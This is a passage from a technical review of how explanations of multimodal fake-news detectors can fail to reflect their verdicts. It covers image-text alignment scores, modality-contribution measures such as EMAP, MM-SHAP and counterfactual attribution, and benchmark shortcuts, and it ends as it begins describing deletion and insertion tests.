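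High scores are ambiguous too. If the text or picture has no recognised person or place, Qi and colleagues set the corresponding score to 1. The flood photograph contains no landmark, so its place score would be 1, the same as for a perfect match.

EM-FEND does have one advantage for explanation, which is that anyone with access to the detector can calculate exactly how much each of the three entity scores contributes to the verdict. The scores go straight into the final layer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. For example, if the person score's weight for "fake" were 2 less than its weight for "real", reducing the score from 1 to 0.18 would shift the balance towards "fake" by 1.64.

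Qi and colleagues don't report these weights. They show several fake posts with low person scores and call the scores easily understood explanations of the detector's decisions. When they removed the entity scores and retrained, accuracy fell by 0.5 points on the Chinese dataset and 1.3 on the English one. They suspect the effect was small because many pictures contain no recognisable entity and the software makes mistakes. On the Chinese dataset, including the scores raised the share of fakes caught from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the share of "fake" verdicts that were correct from 93.2% to 89.7%. So the entity scores probably determine some verdicts, but it would be a mistake to show one as the reason for every verdict.

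### Scores computed beside the verdict

SAFE, an early detector built around similarity, shows how a score can accompany a verdict without contributing to it. Zhou, Wu and Zafarani (2020), in *SAFE*, first have a captioning model describe the picture in a sentence. Neural networks turn that sentence and the news text into embeddings $v$ and $t$, and the similarity score is a cosine rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

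$$s = \frac{1 + \cos(t,v)}{2}$$

The classifier receives $t$ and $v$ but not $s$. The score appears only in an extra training loss,

$$L_s = -\big[y\log(1-s) + (1-y)\log s\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 for fake news and 0 for real news. This loss rewards low similarity for every fake article and high similarity for every real one.

Suppose the flood post were in the training data, labelled fake, with a cosine of 0.6. Then $s$ would be 0.8 and the loss 1.61. If training pushed the two embeddings apart until the cosine was −0.6, the loss would drop to 0.22. But the photograph shows a flood and the caption describes one, so the network has no visible mismatch to learn from. It can reduce the loss only by detecting some other sign that the post is fake, such as a sensational caption, and lowering the similarity when that sign is present.

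After such training, $s$ is partly a second prediction of the label. The score and the verdict will often agree because they come from the same embeddings and the same labels, and this agreement can be mistaken for an explanation. Zhou, Wu and Zafarani present fake articles with low scores and real articles with high scores as evidence that SAFE assesses relevance correctly. Some of the fake examples look mismatched, including a story about a death with a picture of a smiling person. But the loss would favour the same pattern of scores even if the network had learned only to recognise fake-sounding text.

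The extra loss raised SAFE's accuracy from 79.6% to 87.4% on PolitiFact and from 81.4% to 83.8% on GossipCop. A version whose classifier received only the similarity score reached 73.8% on PolitiFact and 81.2% on GossipCop. In that version the score does determine the verdict, but it is still unclear what the score measures.

In *Similarity-Aware Attention Network for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, Dong, Lin and colleagues train CLIP itself with a loss of this kind, so the resulting similarity is no longer an independent measure of how well image and text match. FND-CLIP leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged, so its cosine similarity at least doesn't depend on which posts are labelled fake.

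COOLANT, a detector by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, changes the contrastive targets. In the standard loss, the correct caption has a target of 1 and all others have 0. But if two posts in a batch are about the same flood, the second caption may also fit the first photograph well. COOLANT trains another network to predict which images and texts belong together, and uses its similarities as softer targets. For the first flood photograph, these might be 0.60 for its own caption, 0.35 for the other flood caption and 0.05 for a caption about a rally. A pair counts as matched only if both parts come from the same real post, so here too the real/fake labels affect what alignment means.

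COOLANT also has weights for text, image and fused features. To make these weights more interpretable, Wang and colleagues compute an ambiguity score $g$ from KL divergences, following CAFE, and train the weights to resemble $(1-g, 1-g, g)$. The score is never below 0.5, and a post whose divergences equal the reference value for the whole dataset gets 0.73, which makes its target weights 0.27, 0.27 and 0.73. However, COOLANT classifies posts using the weights from its attention component, and $g$ has no direct effect. Showing a moderator $g$ would therefore reveal only the target weights, which may differ from the weights COOLANT used.

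Removing this guidance lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 90.6% on Weibo and from 90.0% to 89.4% on Twitter. The guidance evidently helped in training, but that doesn't make $g$ the reason for any particular verdict.

### Which words match which patches

An image-text alignment score doesn't show which words matched which parts of the image, even when it affects the verdict. The simplest remedy is a word-region similarity map, which multiplies a word's embedding by each image patch's embedding and colours the patches by the result. Unlike attention weights, these similarities don't have to add up to 1, so the map can be dim everywhere for a word that matches nothing in the picture.

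CLIP is trained to compare whole images with whole captions, so the similarity between one word and one image patch may not reflect how CLIP computed its overall score. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) derives a method that divides the overall score among pairs of words and patches.

A toy model shows the idea. Suppose the picture's embedding is just the sum of its patches' vectors, and the caption's embedding is the sum of its words' vectors. The water patch is (2, 0) and the shop sign is (0, 1), while "flood" is (1, 0) and the city's name is (0, −1). The overall similarity, measured here by the plain product, is (2, 1) · (1, −1) = 1. Multiplying out the sums gives a contribution for each pair:

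| | "flood" | City's name |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 0 |
| Shop sign | 0 | −1 |

The contributions add up to 1. A heatmap of the picture alone would also give the sign a contribution of −1, but it wouldn't show that the sign conflicts with the city's name and is unrelated to "flood".

Real encoders aren't simple sums, so Moeller and colleagues extend integrated gradients to two inputs. For an image $a$ and a text $b$, the model's score is $f(a,b) = g(a)^\top h(b)$, where $g$ and $h$ are the two encoders. They choose a reference image $r_a$ (black) and a reference text $r_b$ (padding tokens), and start from the same kind of four-part difference that Wang and Wang use for interactions:

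$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

This difference equals a double integral of $f$'s mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of an image feature changes with a text feature. Neither encoder depends on the other's input, so the double integral splits into one integral per encoder. Each integral averages the encoder's derivatives, as in integrated gradients. If $J^a$ and $J^b$ are these averages, the contribution of image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

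$$A_{ij} = (a-r_a)_i\,\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)\,(b-r_b)_j.$$

Adding up the features for each patch and each word gives one number per patch-word pair. A reader can pick a word to see its map over the picture, or a region to see its map over the caption.

Apart from numerical error, the contributions add up to the four-part difference. They add up to the similarity score only if the three terms with a reference are close to zero, which may not hold for CLIP. Suppose the post's similarity is 0.27, but any pair containing a black image or an empty text scores 0.18. The contributions would then add up to 0.27 − 0.18 − 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.09, leaving two thirds of the score unexplained. The three reference terms are therefore worth calculating before trusting the map.

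Moeller and colleagues find that CLIP models match objects in captions to the right image regions and that mismatched objects lower the alignment score. How well this works varies a lot between kinds of object and changes on images unlike the training data. Unusual scenes and objects that often occur together, both common in news photographs, cause errors.

The method also explains only the similarity score. In FND-CLIP, that score scales the fused features, so a pair that lowered the similarity may have pushed the verdict in either direction. The method can't directly explain a detector with cross-attention either, because cross-attention makes each modality's features depend on the other input, so the double integral no longer splits in two.

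### From "misaligned" to "fake"

Even when a detector relies on alignment and the explanation correctly shows this, the alignment score may be poor evidence of whether the post is false. The flood photograph, for example, matches its false caption. False celebrity stories often have matching pictures too. *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a well-matched picture paired with a fake story that Miley Cyrus and Liam Hemsworth were about to start a family.

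The opposite error, calling real news fake, can occur when the picture is only loosely related to the text. A report on interest rates may show the outside of a bank, and an article about a new law may show any photograph of parliament. Among Zhou, Ying and colleagues' examples, the real post about refugees has a similarity of 0.277, a fake post about a knife attack has 0.341, and a fake post about a giant turtle has 0.829. Any rule that labels posts fake when they score below a cutoff would misclassify at least one of these three.

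They also plotted the share of real news at each level of similarity. On Weibo, the share rose with similarity, as one would expect. On GossipCop, it first fell and then rose, so over part of the range, better-matched articles were more likely to be fake. A moderator can't interpret a score without knowing how it relates to the label on similar posts.

Liu, Yao and colleagues criticise earlier detectors for assuming that the image and text in real news always align. Their own system sorts posts into four groups, depending on whether the CLIP similarity between image and text exceeds a threshold and whether separate image and text classifiers agree. A trained gate then sends each post to one of four fusion networks. Alignment affects how the system combines the evidence, but a post from any group can be real or fake.

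The experiments leave it unclear how much alignment contributes. On Weibo, the full system scored 92.8%. Removing only the alignment target from the gate's training reduced the score to 81.5%, but removing both targets reduced it only to 91.6%. If the alignment information added 11 points, removing both targets should have lowered the score at least as much. The version without only the alignment target may have trained badly.

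### How far similarity alone goes

In *Similarity over Factuality* (2024), Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues tested image-text similarity alone on out-of-context images, where it ought to work best. They trained a small classifier on a single number, the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the caption. It classified 80.7% of NewsCLIPpings pairs correctly. Three much more complex detectors that also used no outside evidence scored 71%, 77.1% and 81.7%.

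They then added evidence from the web by using the caption to search for images and the picture to search for texts. They kept the best result of each kind and calculated all six cosine similarities among the four items. A classifier given only these six numbers reached 90.0%, about the same as the best earlier system (90.3%). Another simple classifier still performed well when trained on 1% of the training data (710 examples).

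Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested their classifiers on VERITE, a set of 1,000 annotated examples. It contains truthful pairs, out-of-context pairs and miscaptioned images, whose captions get something wrong about the picture, such as the person, date or event. These are the median similarities:

| | Picture and caption | Picture and image found | Caption and text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, truthful | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
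| NewsCLIPpings, out of context | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, truthful | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, out of context | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| VERITE, miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

A picture-caption cosine cutoff of 0.23 would separate the medians for truthful and out-of-context pairs on NewsCLIPpings, but it would label the typical out-of-context pair in VERITE as truthful. The picture-caption cosine alone classified 70.9% of VERITE's truthful and out-of-context pairs correctly, and all six cosines together classified 80.5%.

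Miscaptioned images can hardly be told apart from truthful ones by their pictures and captions, and their captions match the texts found online better than truthful captions do. The classifier with six cosines caught only 12.4% of them, and it distinguished them from truthful pairs with 51.2% accuracy, which is about chance. Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a larger network that uses the six cosines alongside CLIP's embeddings, which caught 13.0%.

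The small classifiers may be the clearest case of a faithful alignment explanation. One of them receives only the cosine similarity between picture and caption, so "this post passed because its picture and caption match" accurately explains its verdict. For the same reason, it would probably pass the flood post.

The success on NewsCLIPpings is partly due to how its makers and later researchers assembled the pairs and the web evidence. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that the truthful pairs come from four large news organisations, so a search often finds the original article. They conclude that their classifiers rely on shortcuts and don't assess whether a claim is true.

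False alarms are another problem, because most posts are real. Qi and colleagues collected 217 fake and 3,353 real posts over nine months from an online detection system. The six-cosine classifier detects 70.8% of VERITE's out-of-context pairs and wrongly flags 10.1% of the truthful pairs. If these rates held for Qi and colleagues' posts, and every fake post were out of context, the classifier would flag 154 fake posts and 337 real ones. Fewer than a third of the flagged posts would be fake.

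### Word order, relations and numbers

Contrastive encoders should have difficulty telling some false captions from true ones because of how they are trained. "Police attack protesters" and "protesters attack police" contain the same words but blame different people. The loss penalises an encoder for confusing them only if both captions appear in the same batch, which probably doesn't happen often. The same is true of captions that differ only in whether a crowd is in front of a building or behind it, or whether three people were arrested or five. An encoder can therefore do well in training while giving such captions nearly identical embeddings.

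Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute their results on miscaptioned images to this kind of weakness, saying that CLIP's similarities don't capture subtle differences in wording. Their experiment doesn't separate word order from names, dates or numbers, so it can't show which differences CLIP misses most.

Larger encoders help with ordinary mismatches. When Papadopoulos and colleagues replaced a small version of CLIP with a larger one, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings and from 74.8% to 80.6% on VERITE's out-of-context pairs. But the 12.4% for miscaptioned images is already the larger version's result.

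Newer models also change the training. CoCa, for instance, combines contrastive learning with caption writing, which should make word order matter more because the model has to produce the words in sequence. This could help with "police attack protesters" but not with the flood post, whose caption may be grammatical and describe the visible scene correctly.

### When a mismatch is good evidence

Alignment is more informative when the deception involves something visible. Zhou, Wu and Zafarani argue that people who invent a story often can't find a genuine photograph of it and have to use a picture of something else. Akhtar and colleagues describe taking unaltered content out of context as one of the most common and easiest ways to create multimodal misinformation. At least some of these cases contain a visible conflict between image and text.

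An explanation is more useful when it identifies a more specific conflict between the text and the image. A cosine similarity of 0.19 gives a moderator nothing to check, but they can check "the text names Dallas Jones, but the picture appears to show Cuba Gooding Jr." within seconds. If EM-FEND's final layer also shows that this conflict raised the score for "fake", the moderator knows that the detector used it.

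## Measuring whether the image or the text decided the verdict

If a detector labels the flood post fake, a moderator may want to know whether the photograph or the caption led to that verdict. Researchers measure this with a modality contribution, a number for how much of the verdict came from the image or from the text. It is coarser than a heatmap because it doesn't identify individual words or patches. But it is easier to check, since there are only two inputs to remove, and it can reveal when a detector ignores one of them.

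### Detectors that get only one input

The oldest check, which needs no explanation method, is to train one detector on the text, another on the image and a third on both, and compare their scores. Volkova, Ayton and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Multimodal Deceptive News Prediction Models*, using 56,691 retweets that had images. About a third came from verified news accounts and the rest from accounts known for disinformation or propaganda.

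The text-only detector had an F1 score of 0.735 and the image-only detector 0.685. The best combination of image, text and lists of biased or subjective words reached 0.738. On a test set of about 5,700 posts, that 0.003 gain over text alone could easily be due to chance. The image-only score is only 0.025 above the 0.66 a detector would get by labeling every post "deceptive".

Volkova and colleagues gave every retweet the label of the news account it came from, and they acknowledge that a disinformation account doesn't post only disinformation. A text-only detector can therefore succeed by recognising how an outlet writes, whether or not a particular post is true, so its success doesn't show that the falsehoods were in the text.

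Whether text, images or a combination works best also depends on the task. When Volkova and colleagues had detectors separate clickbait, conspiracy theories, hoaxes and satire, the text-only and image-only detectors each scored 0.507, and the best combination scored 0.585. When the data included all seven kinds of account, the text-only detector scored 0.267, higher than every combination.

Single-input baselines are more informative about a dataset than about a detector that gets both inputs. Even if the text alone is enough to classify most posts, a combined detector may still have used the image where it supported the same verdict. But a high text-only score shows that the detector didn't need the image, which is a good reason to doubt any explanation in which it compared the image with the text.

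### Benchmarks that one input can solve

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, trained the same small network on CLIP embeddings of the text, the image or both. These are its accuracies on four datasets, with the better of two combined versions in the last column:

| Dataset | Text only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMU-Twitter | 74.7% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 66.9% |
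| Fakeddit | 90.9% | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| NewsCLIPpings (one version) | 50.0% | 53.7% | 84.3% |

On VMU-Twitter, a widely used set of tweets, the image-only network outperformed both combined versions and five published image-and-text detectors, the best of which scored 83.1%. Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned on the test set, as earlier work had, to make the results comparable. With separate data for tuning, the image-only network still scored higher, 81.0% to 77.3%.

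They give two reasons. The first is that VMU-Twitter began as a collection for verifying images, so many of its fakes are edited pictures. The second is that it has only 410 training images for 16,440 tweets, so the same picture appears repeatedly with different text, and a network can learn to classify tweets without using the text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues gave one of their combined image-and-text detectors a single picture with three different captions, it output "true" all three times.

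COSMOS has the opposite problem. Its misleading pairs come from the fact-checking site Snopes, and in a sample of 200 pairs, 41% were false claims with a picture that merely suited the topic. The networks in the table were trained on news photographs with false captions taken from Fakeddit, and adding the picture made their scores worse.

The image and text in Fakeddit posts seem to carry mostly the same information, since either input alone gives about 90%. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined 300 of the posts and judged 41% to be manipulated images. Only about 14% were misinformation that depended on image and text together, and most of the rest were jokes, memes and similar material. They call this a rough estimate. Still, anyone who attributes a Fakeddit verdict to a mismatch between caption and photograph should first rule out the simpler explanation that the photograph looked edited.

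The researchers tried to remove these biases in VERITE, the test set where alignment scores did poorly on miscaptioned images. It has 338 truthful pairs, 338 miscaptioned ones and 324 out-of-context ones. Every photograph from a truthful pair reappears with a false caption, and nearly every true caption reappears with the wrong photograph. The researchers also left out claims with decorative pictures, deleted giveaway words such as "allegedly", and rewrote true and false captions in the same style.

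The repetition limits how accurate a detector can be with only the image or only the text. An image-only detector has to give the same answer to the truthful and the miscaptioned pair that share a photograph, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The other precautions also matter because one input can still be enough to classify most pairs correctly. The out-of-context photographs appear only once, so an image-only detector that recognised all of them could classify 662 of the 1,000 pairs correctly. A text-only detector that recognised every false caption could classify 676 correctly.

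The design works well. Guessing among three classes gives about 33% accuracy. The image-only networks scored 33% to 38%, the text-only networks 33% to 44%, and the combined networks with attention 48% to 52%. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only truthful against miscaptioned pairs, so that no caption appeared twice, the bias returned. One text-only network reached 64.8%, while the version that combined both inputs with attention reached 58.4%.

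### Taking an input away from a trained detector

A baseline compares separately trained detectors. To find out what one particular detector relies on, researchers can train it on both inputs and remove one when testing it. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* did this for 675 combinations of encoders, fusion methods, classifiers and datasets. It also computed SHAP values for the embedding features and added up the image's share:

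| Dataset | Accuracy points lost without text | Accuracy points lost without image | Image's share of SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 5.3 | 10.0 | 53.8% |
| VLDBench | 3.5 | 14.2 | 63.8% |
| MiRAGeNews | 8.5 | 26.6 | 67.1% |

The two measures rank the datasets the same way. MiRAGeNews consists of AI-generated and real news, so its pictures probably contain traces of the image generator, which would explain why they matter so much.

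How much a detector's score drops when the image or text is removed depends on the metric. With one random-forest classifier on MMFakeBench, removing the image lowered macro-precision (precision averaged over the classes) by 18.8 points but accuracy by only 3.8. The choice of metric can therefore make the image seem about five times as important.

The same experiments provide indirect evidence about whether comparing the caption with the photograph improves accuracy. Some of the detectors apply logistic regression to the joined embeddings, so they add a text score to an image score and can't compare the two inputs. They are additive in Hessel and Lee's sense. On MiRAGeNews they averaged 91.6% accuracy, against 89.7% for XGBoost, a decision-tree method that can learn interactions between text and image features.

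Even on MMFakeBench, where 30% of the pairs are mismatches, the best additive design averaged 78.6% accuracy and the best design of any kind averaged 79.0%, so nearly all of the accuracy was available without comparing the image with the text. However, all the encoders were frozen and the classifiers were simple, so detectors with trained cross-attention might learn more from the pairing.

### Removing only the comparison

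Hessel and Lee's test, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), replaces a detector's scores with their closest additive approximation, which keeps the contributions of both inputs and removes only their interaction. For a test set of $N$ posts, they run the detector on every text with every image, use averages of the resulting $N^2$ scores to compute the approximation, and then compare accuracy with and without the interaction.

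For 500 posts this means 250,000 combinations. If the detector encodes image and text separately, only the fusion part has to run for every combination, which reduces the work. Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function comes closer to the detector's scores in squared error.

EMAP was first tested on artificial data in which the label depended on whether a "text" vector and an "image" vector pointed in similar directions. A neural network classified 99.0% of the cases correctly. After EMAP removed the effect of interactions between the two vectors, accuracy fell to 53.8%, close to guessing, as expected.

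On the six social media tasks where EMAP caused practically no loss in performance, the best model and its additive version chose the same label more than 95% of the time on average. Retraining the full model from a different random starting point gave 96% agreement, so removing the interaction between image and text changed about as many labels as retraining did.

However, EMAP detects only interactions that change a label. Suppose a detector outputs 1 if the caption is sensational and the photograph looks edited, and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. EMAP's additive scores are 0.75 if both conditions hold, 0.25 if one does, and −0.25 if neither does. With a cutoff of 0.5, every verdict stays the same, so EMAP finds no loss in accuracy even though the detector isn't additive.

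Hessel and Lee count 16 possible yes-or-no rules for one text feature and one image feature, and an additive model can reproduce all of them except "the features differ" and "the features match". A detector that checks whether a caption and a photograph name the same place uses this kind of rule, so EMAP is well suited to testing whether a detector looks for mismatches.

EMAP can also help with single posts. If the flood post's score is 2 and its additive score is −1, the detector labelled the post fake because of this particular pairing. Hessel and Lee advise caution, partly because the additive score depends on the other posts in the test set. The caption's average score might be quite different across many flood photographs than across photographs of politicians.

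### Dividing one score between image and text

*MM-SHAP* (2022), by Parcalabescu and Frank, turns the Shapley values of words and patches into one percentage per modality. It adds up their sizes, ignoring the signs, and computes the text's share:

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{words}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{words}}|\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{patches}}|\phi_j|}$$

The image's share is the remainder. If two words have the values 0.6 and −0.4, and two patches have 0.3 and 0.2, the text's share is 1.0/1.5, or 67%, because the calculation uses absolute values. With the signs included, the words raised the score by only 0.2 and the patches raised it by 0.5. The share measures how strongly each input affects the score in either direction, so a reader could easily mistake the input with the larger share for the one that pushed the verdict towards "fake".

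The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so it also works for wrong verdicts. For example, a version of the vision-language model ALBEF trained to answer questions about images classified every correct caption as altered in a set of tests with correct and altered captions, but its average text share could still be calculated, at 62.4%. A version trained to find described objects averaged 56.0%. The same architecture can evidently rely on its inputs differently after different training, so a share measured on one detector doesn't apply to another.

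Like other Shapley values, these shares divide any interaction between the inputs and then hide it. The Shapley-Taylor index keeps it separate. Treating the image and the text as two players, let $v$ be the detector's score with neither, one or both of them present. Then

$$\Phi_{\text{image}} = v(\text{image}) - v(\text{none}), \qquad \Phi_{\text{text}} = v(\text{text}) - v(\text{none}).$$

The interaction is the four-part difference that Wang and Wang compute for patches and words, applied here to the whole image and the whole text.

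Suppose the flood post scores 0 with neither input, 0.2 with only the photograph, 1.5 with only the caption and 1.9 with both. The photograph then contributes 0.2, the caption 1.5 and the interaction 1.9 − 0.2 − 1.5 + 0 = 0.2. Ordinary Shapley values give each input half of the interaction, so the photograph gets 0.3 and the caption 1.6.

An explanation should also report the sign of the interaction. Suppose a dragon montage scores 2 on its own, its caption scores 2 on its own, and the two together also score 2. Each input contributes 2, and the interaction is −2 because the inputs are redundant. If the explanation converted the absolute values to percentages, it would report an interaction of 33%, and a reader might think the detector had compared the image with the text.

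### References that reverse the verdict

All of these numbers depend on what "none" means. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids blank inputs by searching for a similar post that gets a different verdict. Its method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, uses one diffusion model to propose edits to the image and another to propose edits to the text. Diffusion models generate realistic content by gradually restoring corrupted inputs.

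The search favours edits that make the original verdict less likely. It accepts an edited pair if the verdict changes and stays changed when the image model adds a little noise to the picture and reconstructs it. The accepted pair gives the "none" score, and restoring the original image, the original text or both gives the other three scores for the Shapley-Taylor split. The method averages this split over several edited pairs and needs the detector's class scores but not its gradients.

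A moderator can inspect the edits and see, for example, that changing the city's name turns "fake" into "real". But the edits also determine the attribution, just as the reference did for the detector that compared places. All the credit goes to the text if the search changes only the city's name, and to the image if it changes only a shop sign.

Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not treat the two inputs equally. The search uses the classifier's scores both to propose and to select text edits, but for image edits it uses them only for selection.

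Their main advantage over most work in this area is that they knew whether each model they tested relied on the image or the text. They paired pictures of coloured handwritten digits with short texts containing a number, then trained one classifier to predict the digit in the picture and another to predict the number in the text. The method identified the right modality for all 100 test inputs of each classifier, and assigned it about 88% of the total on average.

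In the same test, *MM-SHAP* correctly identified the image as the deciding input for only 28% of the inputs to the classifier that had to read the image. It was right for 97% of the text classifier's inputs, but any method that usually picks text would score well there. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also measures the interaction between image and text separately, was right every time for both classifiers.

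Hasić and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the data. In the digit data, a small marker in the corner of the picture or a line in the text sometimes revealed the class. In a set of 2,182 chest X-rays with reports, a hospital's mark on the picture indicated an abnormal result in 6% of cases. The researchers compared each input's three contributions with those of a reference group and flagged inputs with unusual combinations.

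The new method's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random shortcut case as more unusual than a random clean one, was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. InterSHAP did practically as well, with 0.985 and 1.000. The new method was more clearly useful for locating the shortcut. Its image edits overlapped with the planted mark by 0.97 on the digits and 0.84 on the X-rays, where 1 is a perfect match.

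However, the perfect AUROC comes from very few cases. Each X-ray group had 10 inputs and each digit group had 15, before the researchers removed shortcut cases where the classifier hadn't followed the shortcut. At a threshold that flagged every image shortcut and no clean input, the method flagged 73.8% of the text shortcuts.

None of these tests used news, and the shortcuts planted in them were rare. The method looks for unusual reliance, so Hasić and colleagues warn that it may miss common shortcuts. On VMU-Twitter, for example, a detector can classify most posts by the picture alone, so relying on the picture would be normal and would not stand out. The search also takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so it is more practical for auditing a sample of posts than for explaining every verdict.

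### Comparing the measures with human labels

Lin and colleagues built three measures that classify each fake-news post as dominated by the image, dominated by the text or balanced. They compared the results with human labels on 300 posts each from Fakeddit and MMFakeBench.

The first measure, modality benefit, divides credit for a correct verdict by Shapley values. It uses three separate detectors, one for images, one for text and one for both. A correct single-input detector earns 1 and a correct combined detector earns 2. Writing $V$ for these credits, the difference between the two Shapley values simplifies to

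$$\phi_{\text{image}} - \phi_{\text{text}} = V(\text{image}) - V(\text{text}).$$

The combined detector's credit cancels out, so this measure classes a post as image-dominated whenever the image-only detector is right and the text-only detector is wrong, regardless of what the combined detector does. That may be useful information about the post, but it can't explain the combined detector's verdict.

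The second measure, modality flow, does use the internals of a single model. It multiplies attention weights by gradients in the last attention layer of MiniCPM-V 2.6, a large vision-language model, and adds up the results separately for image tokens and text tokens. If the two shares differ by less than 25 percentage points, the post counts as balanced. One of the researchers chose this threshold using labels for 20 other posts.

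The third measure, modality causal effect, separates the main object in the picture from the background and the key words from the rest of the text. It then replaces these parts with blanks or placeholders and calculates which route had the largest effect on a combined score. Some routes lead from one input directly to the verdict, and others pass through the combined detector. Lin and colleagues also let the three measures vote:

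| Measure | Agreement on Fakeddit | Agreement on MMFakeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Modality benefit | 71.7% | 48.7% |
| Modality flow | 65.7% | 50.3% |
| Modality causal effect | 64.7% | 68.3% |
| Vote of all three | 79.3% | 83.3% |
| Always answering "balanced" | about 75% | 73.7% |

The last row shows the baseline, a rule that calls every post balanced. Human labellers classed about three quarters of the posts as balanced, so none of the individual measures did as well as this rule. The vote beat it by about 4 points on Fakeddit and 10 on MMFakeBench. The vote was less reliable when it classed a post as dominated by one input, which is where a moderator would most want an answer. Human labellers agreed with only about 57% of those classifications on Fakeddit.

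Replacing one of the detectors used to compute the measures changed the vote's agreement by up to 11 points on Fakeddit and 23 on MMFakeBench. With a different image-and-text detector, agreement on MMFakeBench fell from 83.3% to 60.0%, well below the agreement from always answering "balanced".

Lin and colleagues reasonably treat this sensitivity as a weakness, since they want to find biased posts in a benchmark, and whether a post is biased shouldn't depend on the detector. But some sensitivity is desirable when explaining a verdict. If one detector uses only captions and another uses only pictures, a faithful measure must give different results for the same post, and at least one will differ from a fixed human label.

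The human labels record what a person could infer from a post. The three graduate students who labelled the posts agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but a detector can use cues that people don't notice.

Lin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, a language model, on only the texts of MMFakeBench, and it classified all 400 validation pairs correctly. MiniCPM-V 2.6 did the same with only the pictures. Yet the labellers judged that 74% of the pairs in their sample needed both inputs.

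A caption alone cannot reveal that its photograph shows another event, so Llama3-8B presumably recognised traces of the older dataset or the generator each text came from. A measure that classed all these verdicts as text-dominated would have described the model correctly but would not have matched the human labels for most posts.

Lin and colleagues did run one check on a detector's behaviour. They hid 60% of the image or 60% of the text from HAMMER, an image-and-text detector, and measured the loss in accuracy on posts that the vote had classed as dominated by one input:

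| Posts classed as | Fakeddit, image hidden | Fakeddit, text hidden | MMFakeBench, image hidden | MMFakeBench, text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-dominated | 5.2 points | 1.8 points | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Text-dominated | 5.1 points | 9.3 points | 6.1 points | 28.6 points |

Within each row, hiding the input labelled dominant hurt performance more, which supports the classification. Across rows, however, hiding the picture hurt performance on text-dominated posts about as much as on image-dominated ones in Fakeddit, and more in MMFakeBench. An "image-dominated" label therefore doesn't mean that HAMMER relied more on the picture for that post than for others.

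### Fusion weights as explanations

Some detectors output modality contributions as part of their normal calculation. Saad Eldien, Gomaa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Multimodal Fake News Detection Models*, present TweFuse-W, which summarises the text in a list of numbers $T$ and the image in a list $V$. A small network called a gate reads both and outputs two weights that add up to 1. The detector then combines the lists and passes the result to a linear classifier:

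$$F = \alpha_T T + \alpha_V V, \qquad \alpha_T + \alpha_V = 1$$

Saad Eldien and colleagues interpret the weights as the reliability of each modality. On a 20% sample of Fakeddit, the average text weight was 0.62 for imposter content, 0.61 for satire and for false connections between image and text, and 0.57 for misleading content. It was 0.51 for true posts and 0.49 for manipulated images. This order is plausible, since the image should get more weight when it has been manipulated.

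But the weights omit the size and direction of what they multiply, just as attention weights omit the value vectors. Suppose the text has a weight of 0.6 and the image 0.4, and the classifier would give $T$ a score of 0.5 for "satire" and $V$ a score of 2. The text then contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the image contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the image has more than twice the effect despite its smaller weight.

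The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. If a detector used weights of 0.6 for text and 0.4 for images on every post, multiplying all its text features by 1.2 and all its image features by 0.8, then setting both weights to 0.5, would leave its verdicts unchanged. But the text would no longer seem more reliable. TweFuse-W's weights vary only slightly between posts, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.07 within each class. The differences between classes are therefore more informative than the fact that most text weights are above 0.5.

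For this detector, the products in the satire example would explain the verdict better than the weights. The classifier is linear, so the two products plus a constant equal the class score. They still wouldn't show what the score would be without the picture, because the gate's weights depend on both inputs and the text would get a different weight.

Saad Eldien and colleagues compared their detector with simpler versions on the same sample. The full version had a macro-F1 (the average F1 over the six classes) of 0.854. A version that joined the two lists without a gate scored 0.833, a text-only version 0.775 and an image-only version 0.700. The gate seems to help a little, but the versions were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't test whether the weights explain any verdict. Setting both weights to 0.5 in the trained detector and counting how many verdicts change would test this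 more directly, without retraining.

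## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the verdict

If the bright patches of a heatmap led the detector to its "fake" verdict, hiding them should lower its "fake" score, and hiding dim patches should change the score much less. Most tests of faithfulness rest on this idea. The tests differ in what researchers hide, what they replace it with, and how they grade the heatmap from the change in score.

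### Deletion and insertion curves

One way to grade a heatmap is to compare it with regions that people have marked. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue that a classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A heatmap that correctly showed this would score lower for highlighting the road. They propose two tests that don't involve human judgement.

In the deletion test, they remove pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and record how the probability of the predicted class changes. In the insertion test, they start from a heavily blurred image and restore its pixels in the same order. For the flood post, let $t$ be the caption, $v_{-q}$ the photograph without the most important fraction $q$ of its patches, and $v_{+q}$ the blurred photograph with only that fraction restored. The two scores are areas under curves:

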